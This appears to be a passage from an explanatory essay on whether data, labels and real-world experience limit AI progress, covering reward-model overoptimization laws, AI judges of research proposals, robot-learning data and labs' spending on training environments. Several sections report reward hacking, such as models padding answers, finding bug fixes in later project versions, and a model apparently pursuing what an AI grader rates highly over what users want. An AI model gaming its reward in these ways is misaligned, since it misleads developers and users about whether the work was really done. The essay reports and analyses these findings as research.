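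A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, links the choices to the scores. If two answers have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the model scored A one point above B but the person picked B, the update narrows A's lead.

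A reward model trained on a fixed number of human judgements can therefore produce as many scores as the developer has chips to compute. Some of those scores are wrong, and a language model trained to score highly will drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. For example, people may prefer longer answers because they tend to contain more information. The reward model may then learn to reward length itself, and the language model learns to pad its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style among the typical results.

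### More compute, worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how soon this happens. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the large model. Then they optimized answers against the smaller models and checked how the large model scored those answers.

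The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted score. A larger n takes more compute and moves the selected answers further from the model's usual ones. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score improves by

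R = d(a − bd)

The constant a sets how fast true quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The improvement peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and then shrinks.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. These values are made up, but the shape is the one Gao and colleagues found. The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true score.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True improvement |
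|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With 60,000 answers, the developer uses about 400 times as much compute as at the peak and gets a worse answer than the best of five. Repeating old text too often mostly wastes compute, at least with good weight decay, but here the extra compute does damage. A developer can stop at the peak, but finding it takes some true judgements because the reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak.

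Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended n to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the true score instead follows d(a − b ln d), which also rises and then falls.

Larger reward models have a smaller b. In the example, halving b to 0.125 doubles the best possible improvement to 2, but reaching it takes about 24 million answers. More labels also raise the peak, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Making the language model larger barely changed the distance at which the peak occurred.

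So compute can still do something with a fixed set of labels if the developer spends it on a bigger reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models which predict unseen comparisons equally well also withstand optimization equally well, whether they owe their accuracy to size or to labels. That would give labels an exchange rate, but probably not at the low end. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. (Some of OpenAI's internal results disagreed about whether larger models need as many.)

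Four passes over the same labels gave the same true score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many labels raised the score substantially. In Qin and colleagues' experiments with ordinary text, by contrast, one extra pass could help nearly as much as fresh text.

Fresh labels are especially useful when they cover the model's current answers rather than those it gave before training. Suppose a developer splits training into k rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if every new reward model is as good as the first, the final true score rises by b × d × ln k. Each doubling of the number of labelling rounds therefore raises the score by the same amount.

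### Labels and compute have to grow together

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the formula for labels that was missing in 2022. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

If the quality of each answer is a random draw from a bell curve, even someone who knows the quality of all n answers can expect the best to be at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. Labels therefore limit how many answers the developer can usefully search through, K limits how hard the developer can search, and the lower of the two limits determines the result.

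For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the two limits meet when n is proportional to M. A developer who wants to choose among ten times as many answers needs about ten times as many labels to benefit. Excess compute is merely wasted in this idealized model, where the developer makes perfect use of the labels, but with a real reward model it can make the results worse.

Because of the square root and the logarithm, the improvement grows very slowly as a developer adds comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to √ln M, a developer with 600 comparisons would need 130 billion to double the improvement.

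Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the best true score each reached with n up to 8,192. The square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Randomly changing a third of the labels made the fit only slightly worse. For the smallest model, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly. Nobody has yet tested the formula on real people, who may be harder to predict than a reward model with noise added.

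Developers can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 law for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can begin to decline before the model has gone through the data once.

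*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better rewards both reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted. But the best combination, with a 32-billion-parameter model, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

### Asking fewer questions

If labels are scarce, a developer can at least choose which comparisons to pay for. If labels are never wrong, a knockout tournament finds the best of 1,000 answers with 999 labels, while comparing every pair takes 499,500, or 500 times as many.

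The benefit looks smaller when measured by answer quality. With about 1,000 labels, a developer could compare every pair among 45 answers and find one roughly 2.2 standard deviations above average. With the same number of labels, the knockout finds one 3.2 standard deviations above average. So a method that uses labels 500 times as efficiently improves the result by less than half.

Real labels contain mistakes, and a single mistake can eliminate the best answer. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) therefore borrowed the Swiss system from chess, which pairs contestants with similar records and eliminates nobody. The system, combined with a rule that favours informative pairs, beat every other method they tried when labels were scarce, including the common practice of picking pairs at random.

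How many labels such methods save depends on the problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of labels its method needs, but the guarantee varies with the problem, so the saving on one dataset is a poor guide to the saving on the next. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks with a definite right answer, using a method that chooses during training which labels to acquire. These methods make better use of human judgements, as better filtering does with web data, but someone still has to supply the labels.

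### Proof checkers

Software can check mathematical proofs without those labels. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof. A small program then checks that each step follows from the rules, and quickly accepts or rejects the proof regardless of how elegant or confident it sounds.

The b in the 2022 law is effectively zero here. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 10,000, it has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one in 60,000 attempts, and further attempts can't make the result worse.

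This depends on the checker being almost perfect. A set of software tests might pass every correct program and also 1% of the incorrect ones. If 10% of a model's attempts are correct, 92% of the programs that pass are correct. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, that share falls to about 1%. Making more attempts produces more passing programs but doesn't change the share that are correct. Tests that are good enough for today's tasks may therefore be useless for much harder ones. The programs that score attempts in synthetic environments can have the same weakness.

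Lean's reliability doesn't fall as the problems get harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, produced with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026. Lean could verify the proof without anyone knowing the answer in advance.

A model can also write new theorems and try to prove or disprove them, so the supply of problems grows with compute. For proving stated theorems, feedback meets the third and fourth conditions about as well as any input could, because compute can replace the human judge entirely and AI can produce more of the signal. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and to decide which theorems are worth proving, since Lean also accepts proofs of trivial ones.

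### Judging research proposals

For questions of that second kind, a developer can use another language model to judge which of two answers is better. Labels from an AI judge take only compute to produce, but they are useful only if they agree with the judgements they replace.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on a difficult case. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researcher had scored higher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time.

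No other model's score was distinguishable from guessing. These models include Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which Baig and colleagues place at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. Even so, doing well on those general tests evidently doesn't mean a model will do well on this one.

The human figure covers only pairs chosen because one researcher was sure of the answer. Without that filter, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, which discussion can fix. They attribute another 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. On many pairs, even a perfect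 AI judge would have no settled human answer to match.

Extra compute helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. It was the only model to improve with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

Some of the errors also look correctable. The models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. If its overall score was 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18, well below the 50% expected by chance. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

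One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The complaint is reasonable, and these limits mean the study tested fairly quick impressions.

A bias like the one towards the original question matters more for training than random error does. Random errors largely cancel out over many labels, which is why Aouad and colleagues still saw steady gains with a third of the labels changed, but a model trained on a consistent preference will learn to satisfy it. Mowshowitz suspects something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that it solves extremely hard problems but seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what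 the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but the 2022 law would lead us to expect it.

Human labels of this quality are slow to produce. Four researchers spent about half an hour each on every question, or 90 hours in total, for 92 usable pairs. If a reward model for research proposals also needed about 2,000 comparisons before it beat guessing, one expert working full-time at that rate would take about a year to produce them. A large company could easily arrange that once, but it would need new labels as the proposals changed, and those labels would still be opinions.

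AI judges can already produce any number of opinions about research, so in a narrow sense the supply expands with compute. But the judgements of most models in this test gave almost no information about which proposal an expert would prefer, and a million such labels would not replace a few hundred good ones. On present evidence, judgements of research fail the fourth condition and probably the third, though Fable 5's gains from longer reasoning leave some doubt about where the ceiling is. The best label would come from carrying out the project and seeing what it found, but the human-written proposals on which these were based were for four-month projects.

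## Learning from the real world, where experience takes time

More chips don't shorten a four-month research project, a drug trial, a drive across town or a sales negotiation. With enough money, a developer can collect a lot of experience quickly by running thousands of real trials in parallel, but still has to wait just as long for the result of each action. In a simulation, faster chips do shorten that wait. Developers can also use compute to learn more from each real trial or to simulate some of the trials instead.

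### More updates for each step

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) measured how far extra training can replace new experience in 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. At each step, the learner observes the figure's position, chooses an action and receives a reward. It stores the step in memory and can reuse it many times to train a network that predicts how much reward each action will eventually bring. The number of training updates per new step is called σ (sigma).

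The experience needed to reach a given score follows

D = D_min + (β/σ)^α

D is the number of steps, and α and β are fitted constants. D_min is the number of steps the learner would need even with unlimited updates. The compute is

C = 10 × N × B × σ × D

where N is the number of parameters and B is the number of stored steps in each update. The best B shrinks as σ grows, so later updates are cheaper.

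On four of the tasks, the fitted formula is D = D_min × (1 + (4.02/σ)^0.69). For the walking humanoid, D_min is about 180,000 steps, which gives these points on the frontier.

| Updates per step | Steps needed | Compute, relative to one update per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 471,000 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 361,000 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 292,000 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 249,000 | 2.5 |

Making eight updates per step instead of one saves 55% of the experience for 1.8 times the compute, which is worthwhile if experience is hard to collect. Going from eight to 16 saves only another 15% and takes 36% more compute. If the formula held far beyond the tested range, getting within 1% of the floor would take about 60 times the compute in the first row.

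On a real robot that took 20 steps a second, making eight updates per step would cut practice time from nine hours to four, and the minimum would be two and a half hours. If each step were a day-long chemistry experiment, even the minimum would be nearly 500 years of laboratory time, which the developer could divide among as many laboratories as it could hire.

How much experience extra compute can save depends on the task. On another group of tasks, a learner making one update per step could cut the experience it needed by at most 36%, even with unlimited updates, compared with 72% for the humanoid.

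Extra updates can also stop reducing the amount of experience needed well before that amount reaches the floor. With many updates per step, the network overfits the experience in its memory and gradually loses its ability to learn from new experience. Rybkin and colleagues got their smooth curves by using smaller batches and smaller adjustments as σ rose. Without such changes, extra updates can make the learner worse.

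They also counted each step of experience as equivalent to about 5 × 10^9 FLOP for the humanoid, to reflect the time a step takes. The best σ for a given total budget of compute and experience fell by about 70% for each tenfold increase in that budget, so reaching higher scores took relatively more fresh experience. A real step takes longer than a simulated one, which would justify more updates per step, but the floor would remain.

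A developer can also use the extra compute for a larger network. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added model size to the formula:

D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

With the same compute, putting all the growth into updates required 26% more experience on average than the best split, and putting it all into model size required 11% more. Fu and colleagues recommend a larger network with a mild increase in updates. Extra training helps a small network less because the learner trains partly on its own predictions, which are poor when the network is small. Fu and colleagues' formula was off by 18% on average when they extrapolated it to larger networks and more updates.

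These are small networks controlling simulated bodies, and the exchange rates may be quite different for a language model learning to negotiate. Still, the formula shows that experience can have a predictable exchange rate with compute and fail the third condition, since no amount of compute reduces the experience a given learning method needs below D_min.

### More demonstrations or more places

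Robots that handle objects often learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Recording another demonstration in the same kitchen is easier than finding another kitchen, so it matters whether more demonstrations in one kitchen can replace demonstrations in new ones.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how the variety of demonstrations affects a real robot arm's performance, using 400 demonstrations in each case. When all 400 showed one arrangement of objects, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. When the demonstrations covered four arrangements, it succeeded in 30 of 40. A training method that paired demonstrations of the same instruction in different arrangements raised this to 35.

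When every demonstration uses the same arrangement, the model can choose the right movement from the instruction alone, so it can do well in training without learning to reach for wherever the object is. Adding more demonstrations of that arrangement doesn't remove this shortcut. In simulation, a model trained on all of the original demonstrations, rather than a quarter of them, still succeeded at least 34 percentage points less often when Chen and colleagues swapped objects or changed the goal.

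Chen and colleagues used compute to supply some of the missing variety by mirroring simulated scenes and replaying the mirrored movements. Together with the paired training, this raised average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. But new examples help only if the model can distinguish them from examples that call for a different action. In one set of tasks, scenes mirrored front to back looked too much like the originals, and success on familiar scenes fell from 94% to 24%.

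In 2025, Lin and colleagues studied places and objects on a larger scale, with over 40,000 demonstrations. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. On a pouring task, going from one training place to sixteen raised the score from 0.14 to 0.74. Additional demonstrations stopped helping at about 50 per combination of place and object. With 32 places and 50 demonstrations in each, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

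Those 32 places may not have been hard to find. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, four people collected enough data for two such tasks in one afternoon. People could quickly supply the variety that compute could not replace. Collecting data for broader skills takes longer. The DROID project needed 50 people and 12 months to record 350 hours of robot data in 564 scenes.

Amirian and colleagues work for Hub Labs, a company that collects varied recordings and so has an interest in their value. But they also report that, with the total fixed at 200,000 video clips, increasing only the variety of scenes, objects or interactions gave no consistent gain. Other groups mostly agree that variety helps. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) recorded people folding clothes and found that, beyond a moderate amount of data, new scenes helped more than further recordings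 in the same scenes. They measured errors in predicted hand movements, though, not a robot's success. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports that ten times as many demonstrations brought one robot model no meaningful improvement when the layouts were fully random, although larger models may benefit.

Simulated places can help too. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compared training in 5, 25 and 2,500 simulated kitchens. After further training on the target tasks, the models scored 53.3%, 56.7% and 62.4%. All the tests were in simulation, so they don't show how well the models' skills would carry over to a real kitchen.

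Punamiya and colleagues found that recordings of people improved real robots, but large gains depended on having some recordings that matched the robot's own task and surroundings. Eight hours of varied recordings did little by themselves, but became useful once the researchers added about two hours of matching ones. This suggests that a small amount of the right real data can make a larger, cheaper collection valuable.

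Variety isn't enough for every task. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that a robot can work in many new places and still lack the precision for delicate tasks, which depends on detailed data about the manipulation itself.

In driving, the scarce data are mostly recordings of unusual events. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that increasing a driving model's training set from 500,000 video segments to two million reduced its error only from 0.880 to 0.874 metres. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model may have needed more compute to benefit from the extra video. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that, for a model that generates driving video, repeated footage worked about as well as fresh footage. This may be because the model learns to remove random noise from video, and the noise is new on each pass. Repeated robot demonstrations do lose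 value, and *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that the 2023 law for repeated text predicts the loss well.

Choosing the right recordings can matter more than adding ordinary ones. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each type of driving would improve the result, and beats other selection methods with up to 80% less data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. Generated video may help supply rare scenarios. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converts videos of unusual situations, such as a police officer directing traffic, into training data for driving models, and reports that the models drive better in simulations of such cases. The method still starts from real footage of the unusual event.

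### Learning algorithms that transfer

Better learning algorithms could reduce the need for all this data. In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson accepts that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. But he expects AI systems doing research inside a data centre to find a learning algorithm that needs as little experience as a person does, or less. AI companies would then use this algorithm to train AI systems to do real jobs.

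Davidson argues that a learning algorithm developed on code and mathematics could also work on a factory floor, because a training method can carry over to new tasks even when the network it trained does not. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but one learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among people who hunted on the savanna, and it also works for string theory.

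AI companies would also have an advantage over evolution, because they could test whether an algorithm transfers to new kinds of tasks. They might develop it on programming tasks and then try it on a video game, specialized accounting software and a few physical jobs. If it failed, they could change it and try again.

The distinction is sound, but most of the examples don't show that sample efficiency transfers. AlphaZero could play as many games against itself as its chips allowed, and the Transformer usually needs a large dataset in each new field. Human learning is the only example that worked in new fields with little data. Even within one group of Rybkin and colleagues' simulated tasks, the same algorithm needed at least 24,000 steps to balance a pole on a cart and at least 380,000 to make a humanoid stand. A company therefore couldn't infer from a low data requirement on digital tasks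 how much data it would need for nursing or plumbing. It would have to find out by trying, and each attempt would take real-world time.

Davidson is unsure that training a network from scratch will become as efficient as human learning. He also sees promise in synthetic data based on a small real sample, in entirely new methods, and in having the network learn from examples while it works, without changing its parameters. He expects some combination of these to succeed, and the human brain at least shows that learning this efficient is possible.

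### The case of self-driving cars

According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, in the AI publication Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give self-driving cars as a counterexample. They argue that the cars improved through repeated practice much as AlphaZero did, but over decades. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. A car company has to limit how fast each version can learn because mistakes on the road injure people.

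Those who expect fast progress argue that the long delay may be due to inefficient learning algorithms, since a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than Waymo's cars needed. That figure somewhat understates the teenager's experience, because it leaves out sixteen years of learning how objects and people move. An AI system could acquire some of that background from video.

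A more efficient learner would need less practice, but the company would still have to show that it was safe. Suppose the company accepts at most one serious crash per million hours of driving. To be 95% confident that a new version meets this standard, it would need about three million hours without a serious crash. A thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take 300 days, and a major change to the software might require another test. More cars would shorten the test but expose more people to an unproven version.

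Simulation could replace some of this driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that driving in a realistic simulator improved as the model's training loss fell, so extra compute and data led to better simulated driving. But a simulator can only test for dangers that its designers included or that appear in its data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a broader objection: he expects AI to need enormous numbers of recorded expert examples in every field and skill, Transformer reports. Davidson replies that this is true of present algorithms, but he expects companies to use different ones. The robot experiments support Patel's view of current methods, since a robot with hundreds of demonstrations could still fail when the objects were moved, but they can't show what future algorithms will need.

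### Recording a thousand people at work

If efficient learners arrive, they will still need some experience of each job. Davidson estimates that 1,000 people per job, recording their screens and wearing head cameras, could provide 300 years of experience in four months. This is right if he means years of working life, since 1,000 people working for four months add up to 333 years.

Amirian and colleagues' collection contains 10,124 hours of recordings from 12,227 people doing 56 types of task, or about five years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Davidson's plan would collect some 670,000 hours for a single job, nearly seven times as much as the largest collection in Amirian and colleagues' comparison. Most occupations have enough workers for this. The plan also calls for a different sort of recording, since the median contributor to Amirian and colleagues' collection recorded 21 minutes, enough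 to show how to sew a seam but not how to manage a workshop.

The recordings total 300 years, but because they run in parallel for only four months, none can follow a two-year negotiation from the first call to the signature. Together they can show a thousand salespeople at every stage of their negotiations, and a learner could piece these stages together. It would have more trouble finding out which early decisions worked, unless old emails and sales records covered the missing months.

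Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that the first attempt would work. He told Transformer that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, AI developers would need months of recordings to begin, and would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments, thinks recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Davidson says messy data is acceptable because people learn from it too, but this again assumes an AI that learns about as well as a person.

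Some skills are specific to one job, such as knowing how a particular factory's oldest machine behaves. Davidson accepts that AI would have to learn these more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job.

Many companies may also refuse to share their data, because their records of customers and methods may be what keeps them ahead of their competitors. If a company gives those records to an AI company, its competitors may soon be using a model trained on them. Davidson acknowledges that companies normally refuse today, and that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

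Davidson offers two replies. First, the data could be worth so much across the economy that an AI company could pay more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares. Second, the AI company could train a separate model that only the firm may use, so the firm would keep its advantage. He finds the second arrangement more convincing.

However, the second reply makes the data problem harder. A firm with 50 negotiators would produce about 17 years of experience in four months, without anyone else's recordings to add to it. Davidson recognizes that learning would be slower without pooling. His forecast depends more on a very efficient learner as more firms insist on private models.

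He also concedes that firms may not trust the AI company to keep its word, that employees may resist training their replacements, and that some owners want to keep running their own business. He thinks competition will overcome much of this reluctance, because a firm that refuses AI will struggle once a rival adopts it. He guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. That guess doesn't cover public hospitals, schools and government offices, which rarely lose customers for adopting AI slowly.

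### Waiting for results

Even an AI system that learned perfectly from every observation would have to wait for some observations to come in. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test. Most people on both sides of the debate accept that such delays will happen, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who otherwise expects very rapid progress.

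Better research can still save a lot of time. Suppose finding a treatment takes five rounds of two-year trials, each based on the results of the last. An AI system that planned well enough to need only two rounds would cut ten years to four. Testing a hundred candidates at once might save another round, if the developer could find enough patients. But if doctors need to know how patients are doing after two years, the work takes at least two years.

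Sometimes researchers can use an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting for the final outcome. They first need good evidence that the sign predicts the outcome, and the most direct evidence comes from a trial that continued until the outcome was known.

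## Money as the common unit: what laboratories pay for data and environments

Most of the inputs that experiments can't convert into compute still have a price. AI companies pay for chips, simulated software and experts' time, so their spending might give an exchange rate. When a company splits its budget in the best way, the last dollar spent on each input brings the same improvement. If a training task then costs $1,000 and a chip-hour costs $2, the last task the company bought is worth about 500 chip-hours.

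### The compute that one task uses up

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what a company should pay for a task from the compute that the task will consume. They used the price of the model Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens. A model wrote about 20,000 tokens per task on an older software test and about 100,000 on the newest training tasks. Because lengths were growing fivefold a year, they expected an attempt to take half a million tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50.

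Training for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, used 64 attempts per task. At that rate, the compute for one task would cost $480 per training run. Companies also reuse tasks in later experiments and models, and a task used five times would consume $2,400 of compute in total.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that data and compute are complements, meaning that a company wastes money if it skimps on either. They compare paying $100 for a task that will use $2,400 of compute to putting "cheap tires on a Ferrari". In August 2025, they predicted that companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They work at Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they have an interest in high prices.

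Suppose the value of a training run is the sum of what its tasks teach, and each task uses $2,400 of compute. Raising the price of a task from $100 to $1,100 then raises its full cost from $2,500 to $3,500, so the expensive task is better value if it teaches more than 1.4 times as much. If compute were free, it would have to teach more than 11 times as much. Expensive compute is therefore a reason to buy better tasks, but the right price also depends on how much an extra $1,000 improves a task, and Erdil and colleagues have no measurement of that.

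The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, accepts the direction of the argument but not the size. In a reply to a reader below his post, he wrote that Mechanize's forecast for the average environment was probably too high by a factor of ten or more. He expected total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on compute for reinforcement learning. He pointed out that many training tasks are short, and that customers can easily pay three times the cost of the compute for a model's output. Companies also have an industrial process for buying more compute but can't expand their purchases of environments as quickly. If a task used only $240 of compute, the $1,100 task in the example would have to teach about four times as much as the $100 one.

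### What the laboratories buy

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. A generator built by He and colleagues produced tasks for 18 cents each. By July 2026 good software tasks were selling for five figures, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese summary of a discussion at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The prices people reported fit Greenblatt's view that companies would pay thousands of dollars for some tasks but not for the typical one.

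An environment for office work is often a copy of a commercial product, such as a spreadsheet program or a booking site, filled with realistic data. A simple website copy costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of the messaging product Slack at around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, and if the Slack copy is used for 300, it adds about $1,000 to the price of each. Coding environments often contain a single task, because a software project is fairly cheap to set up.

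Someone then has to write each task's instructions and a grader that scores the attempts. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the answer in a later version of the project. One founder said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Buyers also want tasks of the right difficulty. The model should succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, and buyers may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A buyer therefore has to recover what it paid for a task before the task becomes too easy for its models.

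Laboratories use environments mainly for reinforcement learning. One supplier estimated that customers ask for environments for this purpose 10 to 20 times as often as for testing models. Some developers also record successful attempts and train a model to imitate them, which is easier than running reinforcement learning at a large scale.

Two founders independently said that a task costs four to five times as much if the supplier promises not to sell it to anyone else. A model learns the same things from the task either way. Most of the exclusive price is for keeping the task from competitors, so the price is a poor measure of how much the task improves the model.

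### Data in the accounts

Total spending on data is harder to find than the price of a task. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. This was a plan rather than a recorded expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, and You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. A billion dollars is about 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in those nine months.

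Much of that compute was used to serve customers. In Epoch AI's rough breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs, research and development accounted for $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion spent on compute. If the split is the same in 2026, the planned $1 billion for environments would be about 9% of spending on research compute. That is close to Greenblatt's one-tenth, although he compared environments with reinforcement learning alone.

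The compute figures come from Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing. Neither EconoTimes nor Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports any figure for data from those filings. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. Compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations account for all but about $5.5 billion of that. The remainder includes salaries and all other expenses, so it is only a loose upper limit on what Anthropic spent on outside data.

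Epoch AI also does not list data separately in its breakdown of expenses at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public. If purchased data falls under "other", it was at most 27% of MiniMax's expenses and 15% of Z.ai's. The broadest recent estimate, which 许 attributes to SemiAnalysis, is that the leading laboratories' data budgets would exceed $10 billion in 2026.

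Even complete accounts would leave data's share of spending uncertain, because companies also use compute to make data. Transformer mentions guesses that this takes around 20% of their compute. At that rate, if a company spends $20 billion on compute and $1 billion on outside data, data's share is about 5% counting only the outside data and about 24% counting the compute used to generate data as well.

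Spending on environments can also be expressed as a number of training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and Anthropic's planned environment budget would pay for about seven such runs.

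The price of compute isn't steady either. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term contracts, according to the amended filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If short-term compute cost twice as much, using long-term contracts for the same chips would have cut the total compute bill from $10 billion to $7.5 billion. Data's share of the budget would then have been higher, even with the same data. The best-proportions argument for a single number assumes that such prices are stable.

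### Are better environments already in the trend?

Greenblatt thinks that better reinforcement learning environments already drove a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would help continue the trend rather than cause a sudden jump. He wrote his post against a popular argument for such a jump, which holds that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments and would make much faster progress once they had good ones.

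He argues that steady trends in AI are made up of many hard-won advances. Each may seem to the people working on it like enough to speed up overall progress, but progress would have slowed without them. He also estimates that quadrupling effective compute brings only about half a year of progress, so better environments would have to be worth far more than a fourfold increase to produce a dramatic jump.

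This is a good reason not to add extra gains from better environments to a forecast based on past progress, which already includes such gains. But it supports using the single number only while companies keep improving environments as they did before. Greenblatt himself says the steady trend depends on effort growing exponentially.

He expects methods for making environments to improve much as algorithms do, making both the environment budget and the training compute more valuable. But he thinks these improvements are less likely than other algorithmic progress to carry over to models several years later, so some of the work may have to be redone. A forecaster who treats every gain in effective compute as permanent would miss this.

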